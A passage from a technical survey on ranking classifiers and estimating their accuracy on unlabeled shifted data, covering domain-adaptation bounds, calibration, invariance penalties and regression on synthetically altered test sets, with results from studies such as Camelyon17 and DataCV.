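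1. Whenever h is wrong on a target input, either h disagrees with r or r is wrong too. So the target error of h is at most its target disagreement with r plus the target error of r.
2. The target disagreement is at most the source disagreement plus D.
3. The source disagreement is at most the source error of h plus the source error of r.

Choosing the r with the smallest sum of source and target error, λ, gives

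target error of h ≤ source error of h + D + λ.

With a source error of 5%, a D of 0.30 and a λ of 4%, the bound is 39%. An earlier version uses the H-divergence in place of D.

For networks, H usually contains the possible final layers on top of fixed features. Each candidate has its own features, so both D and λ can differ between candidates. Leaving out λ, which can't be computed without target labels, can therefore change the ranking. In Stavropoulos's bound, by contrast, λ was the same for every model.

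### The 12,000-model sweep

In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) tested the bound on about 12,000 networks. They used RotatedMNIST (handwritten digits at different angles), VLCS (photos from four collections) and PACS. For each set of training domains, they tried 100 random combinations of settings such as learning rate and batch size. They trained all the networks in the ordinary way and used one architecture per dataset, so the pools were less varied than many real ones. They computed the measures on half of the target inputs and scored the models on the other half.

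Even with λ, the bound ranked models poorly. Its best version had a Spearman coefficient of 0.509 with target error, and without λ this fell to 0.152. Source error alone reached 0.712. Adding a discrepancy to source error can hide differences in source error if the discrepancies vary more between models than the source errors do. For example, a model with a source error of 2% and a discrepancy of 0.90 ranks below one with a source error of 8% and a discrepancy of 0.70.

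The appendix to *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* describes 40 measures, including the entropy of the predictions and two measures of sensitivity. The Jacobian norm measures how much the outputs change when the inputs change slightly. Fisher alignment measures whether the outputs are most sensitive to the same combinations of weights on source and target data.

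The table shows Spearman correlations with target error, averaged over training environments. The first column uses each measure alone. For the other two, Vedantam and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of source error and the measure to known target errors, using either the same weights for all environments (joint) or separate weights for each.

| Measure | Alone | With source error, joint weights | With source error, separate weights |
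|---|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0.712 | – | – |
| Entropy on target data | 0.734 | 0.777 | 0.812 |
| Fisher alignment | 0.441 | 0.092 | 0.727 |
| Jacobian norm | 0.420 | 0.762 | 0.834 |
| MMD, Gaussian similarity | 0.283 | 0.560 | 0.829 |
| H-divergence | 0.151 | 0.360 | 0.753 |
| MMD, means and covariances | 0.100 | 0.733 | 0.808 |

Only target entropy beat source error on its own, and its lead came from RotatedMNIST, where it scored 0.853 against 0.744. Source error was better on VLCS (0.625 against 0.557) and PACS (0.732 against 0.662). Part of entropy's advantage on RotatedMNIST may come from distinguishing easier targets from harder ones, which doesn't help someone choose a model for a single target. Vedantam and colleagues explain this advantage using the example of networks trained on digits rotated by 30 to 75 degrees and tested at 0 and 15 degrees. Entropy correctly indicates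 that 15 degrees is easier, while source error is the same for both targets.

MMD and H-divergence rank models badly on their own, but the last column suggests that they contain information that source error lacks. Using it requires suitable weights, which Vedantam and colleagues fitted to target errors. When the same weights had to be used everywhere, adding H-divergence or Gaussian MMD made the ranking worse than using source error alone.

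Vedantam and colleagues also used target error to decide what to report in the first column. They reversed the sign of any measure whose overall correlation with target error was negative, and from each family of related measures they reported the one with the highest correlation. These choices raise the coefficients, and a user without target labels couldn't make them. A coefficient of 0.10 or 0.15 is therefore weak evidence of any relation. Even a measure with a higher coefficient could be unreliable across datasets. The Jacobian norm's coefficient was 0.83 on RotatedMNIST but close to zero on VLCS and PACS.

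The training method also affects how well some measures perform. The appendix repeats the analysis on VLCS with 3,000 networks trained with Deep CORAL, which makes the means and covariances of the features similar across training domains. Most measures performed about as before, but the MMD measures and the Jacobian norm did not. MMD may be less informative about these networks because Deep CORAL directly reduces the kind of difference that MMD measures.

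### Accurate models with distinguishable domains

In the sweep, the bounds were loose mainly because the divergence was large, as the domains were easy to tell apart. λ was small, so a single classifier on top of the features could still have worked well in both domains.

For example, suppose there are two features. The first is positive for tumor and negative for normal tissue at every hospital, while the second reflects the stain and is −5 at the source hospitals and 5 at the target. A domain classifier that uses the stain is always right, so the discrepancy is as high as possible and the bound is at least 100%. But a tumor classifier that uses only the first feature makes no mistakes at the source or target hospitals. A tumor classifier's accuracy at the target depends on whether it uses the direction in which the domains differ, and the discrepancy doesn't measure this.

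Low discrepancy doesn't guarantee accuracy either. A network that maps every input to the same point has a discrepancy of zero, but it predicts the same class for every input. Two domains can also have identical feature distributions with the classes swapped, so that tumor in one looks like normal tissue in the other.

In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues measured how accurately a linear classifier could identify the domain from a network's features. They used networks trained with several methods on Camelyon17 and on their own version of Colored MNIST. On Colored MNIST, the classifier's accuracy had a correlation of 0.4 to 0.5 with the network's error on unseen domains for most methods, but they found no correlation on Camelyon17.

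One of their comparisons resembles the two-dimensional example. They trained only a final layer on Camelyon17, using fixed features from a network pretrained on ImageNet without labels. The hospitals remained easy to tell apart in these features, yet the error at the test hospital was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch. The networks also differed in architecture and pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discrepancy. But choosing models whose features differ little between hospitals could have meant rejecting the better one.

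### Combining a penalty with source performance

A penalty alone can't exclude useless models, so a practical criterion has to combine it with source accuracy or source loss. Kamath and colleagues tested one such criterion by training 100 networks on Colored MNIST with the IRM penalty and random settings, then selecting the one with the lowest sum of source loss and 10⁶ times the penalty. IRM networks generally had lower target loss than ordinarily trained ones, but the selected network did notably worse on the target than always outputting zero. In the variant where shape was the more reliable signal, the selected network did about as well as always outputting zero.

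Arjovsky and colleagues avoided this problem in the original IRM experiment by using target labels. They chose the settings for IRM by performance on the test set, according to Kamath and colleagues, who add that there was no known principled way to set the penalty's weight.

These studies provide little direct evidence on how well invariance penalties rank models. The 40 measures in the large sweep include neither the IRM penalty nor the variance of risks, and none of the experiments above reports a rank correlation between either penalty and target accuracy. The theory shows that the penalties can fail, but not how often they would misrank an ordinary pool of models.

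Someone with several labeled domains can also hold one out of training and choose the model that is most accurate on it, which requires no penalty weight. Galstyan and colleagues measured how well accuracy on one unseen domain correlated with accuracy on others during training. On Colored MNIST, the correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.98 depending on the training method. On Camelyon17, accuracy at one unseen hospital had essentially no correlation with accuracy at another.

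## Studies of calibration as a predictor of ranking

A hospital choosing a classifier could use calibration in two ways. It could rank the candidates by their average confidence on the new slides, which works only if calibration carries over from source to target data, so that each candidate's confidence still matches its accuracy. It could also choose the candidate that is best calibrated on labeled source slides, which works only if good source calibration goes with high target accuracy.

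### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compute it by sorting n predictions into bins by confidence and comparing accuracy with average confidence in each bin Bₘ:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|.

Suppose a classifier's predictions on 100 labeled patches fall into two bins:

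| Confidence range | Patches | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–80% | 40 | 70% | 75% |
| 80–100% | 60 | 95% | 90% |

The gap is 5 points in each bin, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.05. Over all 100 patches, average confidence is 85% and accuracy is 84%. These differ by only one point because the two gaps have opposite signs and partly cancel.

A low ECE doesn't imply high accuracy. If half of the patches contain tumor, a model that gives both classes a probability of 50% on every patch has an ECE of zero. For this reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studies how to recalibrate language models used as judges, relies mainly on other measures, including the Brier score. This score is the squared error of the predicted probabilities, and it penalizes uninformative predictions as well as miscalibrated ones.

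### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's logits by one positive number T, the temperature. A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. Predictions don't change because the largest logit stays the largest. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) choose the T that makes held-out source labels most likely.

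Suppose a tumor classifier's two logits differ by 2 on every patch. Its confidence is 88% at temperature T = 1, 73% at T = 2 and 98% at T = 0.5. All three versions make the same predictions, but average confidence ranks the T = 0.5 version first. Models from different developers may have been calibrated differently, or not at all, so their average confidences aren't directly comparable.

In two-class tasks, ATC doesn't have this problem. A two-class model's confidence is

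1 / (1 + exp(−|z₁ − z₂| / T)),

which rises with the logit difference |z₁ − z₂| at any temperature. Garg and colleagues set ATC's threshold to match source accuracy, so it moves with the temperature. If it corresponds to a logit difference of 1.5, it is 0.82 at T = 1 and 0.68 at T = 2, and the same patches exceed it both times. Temperature scaling therefore can't improve ATC's poor ranking of the Camelyon17 classifiers.

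With three or more classes, the temperature can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence, and this can change ATC. For example, the logits (1, 0, −10) and (1.5, 0, 0) give confidences of 0.73 and 0.69 at T = 1, but 0.88 and 0.91 at T = 0.5.

### When average confidence ranks two models correctly

Let a_A and a_B be the target accuracies of models A and B, and let o_A and o_B be their overconfidence on the target data, meaning average confidence minus accuracy. Average confidence is then a + o for each model, and the difference between the two is

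(a_A + o_A) − (a_B + o_B) = (a_A − a_B) − (o_B − o_A).

If A is the more accurate model, average confidence ranks it first exactly when

o_B − o_A < a_A − a_B.

Suppose model A has a target accuracy of 90% and an average confidence of 92%, while model B has an accuracy of 86% and an average confidence of 93%. B's accuracy is 4 points lower than A's, but its overconfidence is 5 points higher, so ranking by average confidence puts B first.

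The same condition applies to DoC, except that it concerns the growth in overconfidence from source to target, because DoC subtracts each model's overconfidence on source data. If B's overconfidence grows more than A's, the extra growth must be smaller than the difference in accuracy.

Checking either condition requires target labels, as does a stricter test that uses ECE on the target data. A model's average confidence can't differ from its accuracy by more than its ECE, so average confidence must rank two models correctly if their accuracy gap exceeds the sum of their ECEs.

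Agreement can also rank models well when calibration is poor. Yu and colleagues found that it ranked models better on RxRx1 than on ImageNet-R, although calibration was much worse on RxRx1.

### Does calibration carry over to shifted data?

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared several ways of improving calibration. They tested image classifiers on 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities, and ad-click models on data with some categorical values replaced by random ones. The table shows the median and then the upper quartile of ECE over the shifted versions of each dataset. Dropout here means averaging many predictions made with random parts of the network switched off, and an ensemble averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks.

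| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Ad clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.085 / 0.116 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.100 / 0.141 |

Temperature scaling on source data lowered the calibration error on corrupted images, but the error still grew as the corruption intensified. On the ad data, it made calibration worse. Ovadia and colleagues conclude that better calibration on source data usually doesn't translate into better calibration under shift.

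Differences of this size could easily disrupt a ranking. If the median errors on CIFAR-10 consisted entirely of overconfidence, average confidence would overestimate the ordinary network's accuracy by 9 points more than the ensemble's. It would rank the ensemble higher only if the ensemble were more than 9 points more accurate.

Minderer and colleagues reach a more favorable conclusion by comparing architectures instead of calibration methods. Among 180 image classifiers from 16 families, the families with the best calibration on ImageNet also tended to have the best calibration on its shifted versions. Under synthetic corruption, calibration declined more slowly for vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, neither of which relies on convolutions, than for the other families, even after temperature scaling. This difference is a problem for ranking a mixed pool. If the growing calibration errors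 are mostly overconfidence, average confidence will increasingly favor the other families as the shift gets stronger.

Recent studies of large pretrained models again find that corrections fitted on source data fail under strong shift. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that such corrections improved calibration on mildly corrupted images but could worsen it under severe shift. For ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, they reduced ECE on ImageNet-V2 but increased it on ImageNet-A. This can happen when a model is underconfident on source data. Suppose a model has 90% accuracy and 80% average confidence on source data, and both fall to 75% on the target. Its average confidence on the target matches its accuracy without correction, but a correction that raises its source confidence to 90% would make it overconfident on the target.

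*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite images and found that temperature scaling left ECE almost unchanged under added cloud (0.400 before scaling, 0.403 after). Replacing the usual final classifier with a Gaussian process, which gives less confident predictions on unfamiliar inputs, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud at comparable accuracy. If both versions were ranked by average confidence, the usual classifier would rank higher because it is more overconfident.

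A change in class shares can also make a model poorly calibrated. Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, tested two-class models for chest X-rays. In one test set, 38% of the images showed fluid around the lungs, and they resampled it to vary that share from 5% to 95%. Average confidence estimated accuracy well only at the shares where calibration error was low. In preliminary experiments, temperature scaling did not conclusively improve their accuracy estimates.

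### Does source calibration predict target accuracy?

Temperature scaling can greatly reduce a model's source ECE without changing its accuracy on any dataset, so source calibration can't determine target accuracy. The two could still be correlated among models as their developers release them, but the correlation may be positive or negative.

Guo and colleagues compared two networks on CIFAR-100 without distribution shift. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate than a small five-layer network but far more overconfident, while the small network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. Late in one ResNet's training, test error fell from 29% to 27% even as the likelihood the model gave to the correct labels also fell. Choosing the best-calibrated model or checkpoint would have meant accepting lower accuracy.

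Within most of the model families that Minderer and colleagues studied, larger models were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated on ImageNet. Under strong corruption, the larger models were usually both more accurate and better calibrated. Choosing the model with the lowest source ECE within a family would therefore tend to select a smaller, less accurate model.

Source ECE can also be nearly the same for models pretrained on very different amounts of data. Minderer and colleagues pretrained one ResNet architecture on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. More data consistently raised accuracy, but after temperature scaling the three ECEs were 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185.

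Among the ResNets, Minderer and colleagues found that lower ECE went with higher accuracy for some numbers of bins and with lower accuracy for others. More bins leave fewer examples in each, so random variation adds more to the measured error. With 100 examples per bin, a perfectly calibrated model with 50% accuracy in every bin would have a measured ECE of about 0.04, and one with 95% accuracy in every bin would have about 0.017. Ranking by ECE with many bins can therefore favor more accurate models even when they are no better calibrated.

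The most direct test is in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, 2022). They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks, using nine architectures and various training settings, and evaluated them on 172 pairs of source and target datasets. For each pair, they computed Spearman's coefficient between each source measure and target error, then averaged the coefficients with equal weight for each of ten tasks.

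Source error had the highest average coefficient of the source measures (0.49), while source calibration did not predict target error. Wenzel and colleagues also fitted a straight line predicting target error from source error, then correlated each of the other measures with the residuals to see what it added. The other measures added limited information at most.

The average hides strong relationships with opposite signs. Better-calibrated models had higher target accuracy on Terra Incognita, a set of camera-trap photos, but lower target accuracy on satellite images. A user without target labels wouldn't know which relationship to expect. The relationship with source accuracy was more consistent in direction, since Wenzel and colleagues never saw target accuracy systematically fall as source accuracy rose.

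Wenzel and colleagues also found that calibration carried over worse from source to target than any other measure they tested, which seems to contradict Minderer and colleagues. The results may differ because Minderer and colleagues compared families of ImageNet models, while Wenzel and colleagues also varied the fine-tuning settings and the amount of training data, across many tasks.

Language models can also differ in calibration when their accuracy is nearly the same. *CALIBER* (2026) compares methods for training language models on math problems to give well-calibrated confidence. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, accuracy was about 5% for every method, but the methods differed in ECE and in how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Some methods with low ECE separated them poorly.

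### Calibration across several training domains

*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder et al., 2021) proposes checking calibration separately in each training domain. If a classifier gives a group of patients a 90% probability of illness, but 85% of them are ill at one hospital and 95% at another, it may be relying on a feature whose link to illness varies between hospitals. Checking calibration only on the pooled patients would hide the difference.

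A linear classifier shows why the check can work. Suppose its score follows a normal distribution within each class, with the same variance v in both classes, means of m/2 and −m/2, and equally common classes. At a score s, the log odds of the positive class are then

s · m / v.

Calibration in every domain requires m/v to be the same in all of them. If m/v is 2 at one hospital and 3 at another, a score of 1 corresponds to a probability of 88% at the first and 95% at the second, so no single confidence for that score is correct at both hospitals.

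The ratios could match by coincidence, but this is less likely with more domains. Wald and colleagues prove that, in a model of this kind, a linear classifier calibrated in every training domain ignores all the varying features if there are more than twice as many training domains as such features. The domains must also differ in a sufficiently general way. If one of the five Camelyon17 hospitals is the target, the other four are enough for only one varying feature.

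Calibration can also rule out models that the IRM penalty doesn't. In the second example from Kamath and colleagues, two models that adjust their confidence to the digit's color had zero penalty. But when color contradicts shape, shape is right 69% of the time in the first training domain and 75% in the second, so neither model can be calibrated in both. The IRM penalty misses this because it uses only one average per domain, in which errors at different confidence levels can cancel. Calibration doesn't rule out the model with all-zero output, which is calibrated in both domains.

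Wald and colleagues suggest excluding such models by requiring source accuracy above a threshold, then choosing the remaining model with the lowest average ECE across training domains. The user sets the threshold, which can change which model is chosen. In the first example from Kamath and colleagues, a threshold of 80% would exclude the better model, which uses only shape and has a source accuracy of 75%.

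Wald and colleagues tested the criterion on 300 models trained on Colored MNIST with three methods. Average ECE had a Pearson correlation of −0.92 with target accuracy, compared with −0.59 for the IRM penalty. Colored MNIST suits the criterion well because the shortcut's reliability already differs between the training domains.

On real data, the benefit of treating domains separately is less consistent. Wald and colleagues adjusted the outputs of trained networks with isotonic regression, which fits an increasing function from the model's score to the probability of a class. Unlike temperature scaling, this can change predictions by moving the score threshold for the positive class. For ordinarily trained Camelyon17 networks, fitting the function to pooled data raised average accuracy at the unseen hospital from 66.7% to 71.2%. A version designed to limit the worst error in any training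 domain also reached 71.2%. On satellite images, however, this version reached 37.2% accuracy in the worst region, compared with 33.1% for the pooled fit.

Wenzel and colleagues tested whether calibration on additional domains predicts target accuracy, and again found that the direction of the relationship depended on the task. Models that were better calibrated on those domains tended to have higher target accuracy on Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects in several styles, but lower target accuracy on DomainNet. Accuracy on the additional domains was the strongest predictor in their study, and adding it to source accuracy substantially improved prediction. However, Galstyan and colleagues found no such benefit across the Camelyon17 hospitals.

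## Regression on altered test sets: dataset distance and synthetic corruption

In the study by Wenzel and colleagues, accuracy on additional labeled domains predicted target accuracy better than any other measure. A developer with only one labeled domain can create more by altering copies of its images, such as by rotating them or replacing their backgrounds. The labels stay valid because a rotated picture of a dog still shows a dog. Testing a classifier on many of these altered datasets shows how its accuracy responds to changes in the data, and a regression fitted to the results can estimate the classifier's accuracy on a new, unlabeled dataset.

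### Estimating accuracy from distance

Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, use the distance between datasets for this purpose:

1. Take a set of labeled source images that the classifier did not see in training.
2. Make many altered copies of the whole set. For each copy, replace the backgrounds with a patch from a random photo, then apply three of six transformations: rotation, translation, and changes in contrast, color, brightness or sharpness.
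3. Measure the classifier's accuracy on each copy and the copy's distance from the training data.
4. Fit a line that predicts accuracy from distance.
5. Measure the distance between the training data and the unlabeled target data, and read the estimated accuracy off the line.

The distance compares the features in the classifier's second-to-last layer. Let μ_S and Σ_S be the mean vector and covariance matrix of these features on the training data, and μ and Σ those on the other dataset. The Fréchet distance is

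FD = ‖μ_S − μ‖² + Tr(Σ_S + Σ − 2(Σ_S Σ)^(1/2)),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the mean changes from 0 to 2 and the standard deviation from 1 to 2, the distance is 4 + 1 = 5.

Suppose four altered copies have distances of 2, 6, 10 and 14, and the classifier's accuracies on them are 90, 84, 74 and 68%. The least-squares line is

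estimated accuracy = 94.2 − 1.9 · FD,

so a target dataset at a distance of 5 gets an estimate of 84.7%.

Deng and Zheng tested a digit classifier trained on MNIST and a twelve-class object classifier trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photos. Across the altered copies, the Spearman correlation between distance and accuracy was about −0.91 for both classifiers. The table shows estimates for five real datasets. The neural network is a more flexible regression that also uses the mean features and a condensed form of the covariances. The last column gives the share of inputs whose predictions have confidence above 0.7, which requires no regression.

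| Dataset | True accuracy | Line | Neural network | Confidence above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (digits) | 25.5% | 26.3% | 27.5% | 10.1% |
| USPS (digits) | 64.1% | 50.1% | 64.1% | 43.6% |
| Pascal (objects) | 86.1% | 83.9% | 87.8% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet (objects) | 88.8% | 83.2% | 91.8% | 90.2% |
| Caltech (objects) | 93.4% | 79.8% | 89.4% | 93.3% |

The line puts the three object datasets in the reverse order. Caltech's pictures have prominent objects on simple backgrounds, which makes them easy to classify but very different from the COCO photos. Deng and Zheng, in *Appendix for Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, cite the Ben-David bound as the reason to expect lower accuracy at greater distance. But the bound only limits how high the error can be, so a distant dataset like Caltech can still have a low error.

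The neural network did much better than linear regression, with a root-mean-square error of 1.5 points on digits and 3.0 on objects, compared with 9.9 and 8.6. But it needs more altered copies, whereas linear regression works well with 50. Counting confident predictions had the lowest error on objects, 1.5 points, but an error of 18.1 points on digits. Raising the confidence threshold to 0.9 increased the error on objects to 7.0 points. ATC later replaced this arbitrary threshold with one fitted to source data.

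Deng and Zheng warn that the regression returns an estimate even when it doesn't apply, for instance when the target data contain entirely different classes.

### Why distance alone can't rank models

So far, the regression has estimated one classifier's accuracy on several datasets, but the hospital needs to rank 45 classifiers on one dataset. A distance computed from raw images, or from the features of one fixed network, is the same for all 45 classifiers and can't rank them. Guillory and colleagues use the regression to predict the drop in accuracy, then subtract this drop from source accuracy. If all the classifiers share the same distance and regression line, they have the same predicted drop, so their ranking is the same as the ranking by source accuracy.

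Distances computed in each classifier's own features differ between classifiers, but they aren't on a common scale. Multiplying all of a network's features by 10 and dividing its final-layer weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but raises the Fréchet distance by a factor of 100. Duplicating every feature and halving the final-layer weights also leaves the predictions unchanged but doubles the distance. Ranking by distance could therefore favor networks with smaller or fewer features.

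Fitting a separate line for each classifier solves the scale problem, because a distance that is 100 times as large gets a slope that is 100 times as small. Suppose classifier A has the line from the earlier example and a target distance of 5, so its estimate is 84.7%. Classifier B has the line

estimated accuracy = 92 − 0.01 · FD

and a target distance of 400, so its estimate is 88%. B ranks first even though its distance is 80 times as large and its line starts lower.

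The regression method doesn't require new annotation, because the altered copies keep the labels of the source images. It does require those labeled images, access to each classifier's features and a lot of computation. With 50 copies, the hospital would have to run 2,250 evaluations for its 45 classifiers.

It also has to assume that each line holds for its own slides, or at least that the errors are similar for all the classifiers. A target like Caltech might lower every classifier's estimate by a similar amount, which would have little effect on the ranking. Deng and Zheng tested only one classifier per task, so their results can't show how similar these errors are.

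A regression can also use the fall in average confidence, f, instead of a distance. If all models share a fitted slope k, the estimate for a model with source accuracy a is a − k·f, apart from a constant. DoC is the case k = 1. In the earlier DoC example, model A had a source accuracy of 0.92 and a fall of 0.055, while model B had 0.90 and 0.005. B ranks above A only if k is above 0.4, so the choice of altered datasets used to fit k can change which model ranks first.

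### Lines fitted on synthetic corruption

Using a range of ImageNet classifiers, Guillory and colleagues tested whether regressions fitted on synthetic shifts, such as those in altered copies, transfer to natural shifts like the hospital's. They grouped similar shifts together so that no regression was tested on a shift closely resembling one it was fitted on. The inputs to the regressions included the Fréchet distance, maximum mean discrepancy, and how well a domain classifier could separate the datasets.

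Most of these measures were informative about new kinds of synthetic corruption, but on natural shifts, regressions on the distances did worse than plain average confidence, which needs no fitting. A regression on the fall in average confidence transferred better, reducing the error on natural shifts by about 46% compared with the other methods.

Deng and colleagues made a similar check with scores computed from predictions. For a DenseNet-121 network, they plotted accuracy against each score on the 95 datasets of ImageNet-C, which apply 19 kinds of corruption at five intensities to ImageNet images. A straight line fitted well, with an R² of 0.995 for the nuclear norm, 0.977 for ATC and 0.964 for DoC. They then added six natural test sets: three versions of ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. All six lay close to the nuclear norm's line, but ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet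 lay away from the lines for ATC and DoC, so a close fit on synthetic corruption didn't guarantee a good estimate on natural data.

The nuclear norm also transferred well in the other plots, including one with the line fitted on corrupted bird photos and tested on bird paintings. Other scores tended to underestimate accuracy on the harder test sets.

The quality of the fit can depend on both the model and the kind of corruption. For ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, ATC had an R² of only 0.409 on ImageNet-C but 0.982 on a second benchmark, which uses the three-dimensional layout of each scene to add more realistic blur, fog and lighting. The nuclear norm had 0.967 and 0.976 on the same two benchmarks. Fitting a separate ATC line for each model on ImageNet-C would give a reliable line for DenseNet and a poor one for ConvNeXt, and such a difference can change how models rank.

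### New subpopulations in BREEDS

Even a line fitted partly on natural data may not transfer to another kind of shift. Garg and colleagues tested this on the BREEDS datasets. They fitted a line from DoC to accuracy on labeled test sets with the original subpopulations, under both synthetic and natural shifts, then applied it to test sets with new subpopulations.

On Living-17, the fit reduced DoC's average error from 24.41 to 13.26 points, but ATC's error was only 10.22 without any fit. The table shows the errors on the other three datasets, in percentage points.

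| Dataset | DoC without fit | DoC with fit | ATC without fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 22.2 | 8.6 | 8.0 |
| Entity-30 | 24.7 | 12.3 | 10.2 |
| Nonliving-26 | 29.9 | 18.1 | 19.4 |

Fitting helped DoC on every dataset, and on Nonliving-26 it put DoC slightly ahead of ATC. Error remains because the relation between DoC and accuracy follows a different line for new subpopulations. Suppose DoC estimates 80% accuracy on two test sets, but the true accuracy is 70% on the one with familiar subpopulations and 55% on the one with new ones. A line fitted to the familiar set lowers both estimates to 70%, which reduces the error on the new set from 25 points to 15.

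Garg and colleagues object that choosing suitable datasets for the fit, even simulated ones, requires knowing a lot about the shift in advance. The hospital could imitate a different stain if it knew staining was the main difference, but it might not think to imitate a type of tumor that the other hospitals had never seen.

### The DataCV challenge

The DataCV challenge, a 2023 competition at a computer vision workshop, tested the regression approach with far more altered data than most users would have. The organizers applied Deng and Zheng's transformations to the CIFAR-10 test set to make 1,000 labeled datasets for the contestants. Contestants then had to predict the accuracy of two fixed networks, ResNet-56 and RepVGG-A0, on 100 unlabeled test sets.

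The winning entry had a root-mean-square error of 6.37 points, and the best baseline had 10.74. *K-means Clustering Based Feature Consistency Alignment for Label-free Model Evaluation* (Miao, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes the entry that came second, with an error of 6.85. The entry combines several methods, including a new one that sorts each dataset's features into clusters and measures the Fréchet distance between the cluster centers.

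They also compared the individual methods on labeled validation data. The table shows the root-mean-square errors for ResNet-56, in percentage points, after fitting a line for each method.

| Input to the regression | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.1 with corruption | Photos from Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 2.2 | 9.7 | 2.7 |
| ATC | 11.4 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Fréchet distance | 7.5 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
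| Fréchet distance between cluster centers | 10.0 | 8.8 | 3.9 |

The Fréchet distance gave the best estimates on corrupted images, while average confidence gave the best ones on both natural datasets. This agrees with what Guillory and colleagues found on ImageNet.

Miao and colleagues then generated another 1,000 altered datasets with the same procedure and repeated the fits. The Fréchet distance's error rose from 7.5 to 11.3 points on CIFAR-10.1 and from 4.7 to 8.3 on the Flickr photos, while the errors for average confidence changed by less than one point. So two developers following the same procedure could get quite different estimates from the Fréchet distance only because their random alterations differ.

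Averaging the estimates of five methods, including one based on rotation prediction, lowered the overall validation error for ResNet-56 to 3.6 points. Removing methods whose estimates were far from the others lowered it to 2.9. The entry's error in the competition was much larger, perhaps partly because the removal step involves a manual choice and a threshold that can be tuned on the validation data. The competition's test sets may also have been harder.

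The leaderboard measured only how accurate the estimates were, not how often an entry identified the better of the two networks on a test set.

### Ranking cities and product categories

A more recent study, *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025), does measure ranking, but of domains rather than models. It keeps a text classifier fixed and ranks domains by the classifier's accuracy on them. The tasks are detecting offensive tweets from 15 US cities and classifying the sentiment of Amazon reviews in 15 product categories.

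Their main method replaces dataset distance with a second model that predicts which inputs the classifier gets wrong. This error predictor learns from the classifier's known mistakes, through either training or examples in a prompt. Domains with fewer predicted mistakes rank higher. The table shows average Spearman coefficients between the predicted and true rankings of the domains.

| Method | Cities | Product categories |
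|---|---|---|
| Error predictor, Gemma-3-12B | 0.635 | −0.015 |
| Error predictor, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.625 | 0.392 |
| Error predictor, RoBERTa | 0.419 | −0.057 |
| Error predictor, linear model | 0.126 | 0.346 |
| Semantic drift | 0.042 | 0.302 |

Semantic drift is a baseline that compares text embeddings of the predicted labels with those of the possible labels. It was almost useless for ranking cities and only weakly informative about product categories. The best error predictor for cities did no better than chance on product categories, so a method that works well on one task can't be assumed to work on the other.

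Rammouz and colleagues attribute the weaker results on reviews to smaller differences in accuracy. The standard deviation of accuracy was 2.8 points across cities but only 1.5 across product categories. In a separate test, they widened the differences by adding artificial errors, and the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.8.

The spread probably explains only part of the difference between the two tasks. If an estimator has independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, its expected correlation with accuracy is 0.81 for a spread of 2.8 points and 0.60 for a spread of 1.5. Gemma's correlation fell much further, from 0.635 to about zero, so it probably also predicted errors less well on the reviews.

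### Using distance to choose a labeled stand-in

Distance can help rank models if we use it to choose a dataset to test them on. Sun, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking Models in Unlabeled New Environments*, look for labeled data that resemble the target and rank the models by their performance on those data. The distance is the same for every model, so the ranking comes from the labels.

The task was person re-identification, which means finding pictures of the same person taken by different cameras. The 280 models came from 28 methods, each saved at ten stages of training. Among individual labeled datasets, those with a smaller Fréchet distance to the target ranked the models better, with a correlation of −0.88 between distance and ranking quality.

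They also built a stand-in from several datasets:

1. Pool the labeled images, and sort the people in them into 20 clusters by appearance, using features from one fixed network.
2. Compare each cluster with the target by Fréchet distance and by the difference in how much the features vary.
3. Draw 500 people from the pool, with a higher probability for people in clusters that resemble the target.

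The table compares this stand-in with source performance and a random mix of the labeled datasets by their Spearman correlation with the models' true target performance. MSMT17, DukeMTMC and Market-1501 are image datasets from different camera networks.

| Source | Target | Source performance | Random mix | Matched stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSMT17 | DukeMTMC | 0.320 | 0.725 | 0.858 |
| MSMT17 | Market-1501 | 0.335 | 0.643 | 0.884 |
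| Market-1501 | DukeMTMC | −0.119 | 0.713 | 0.939 |
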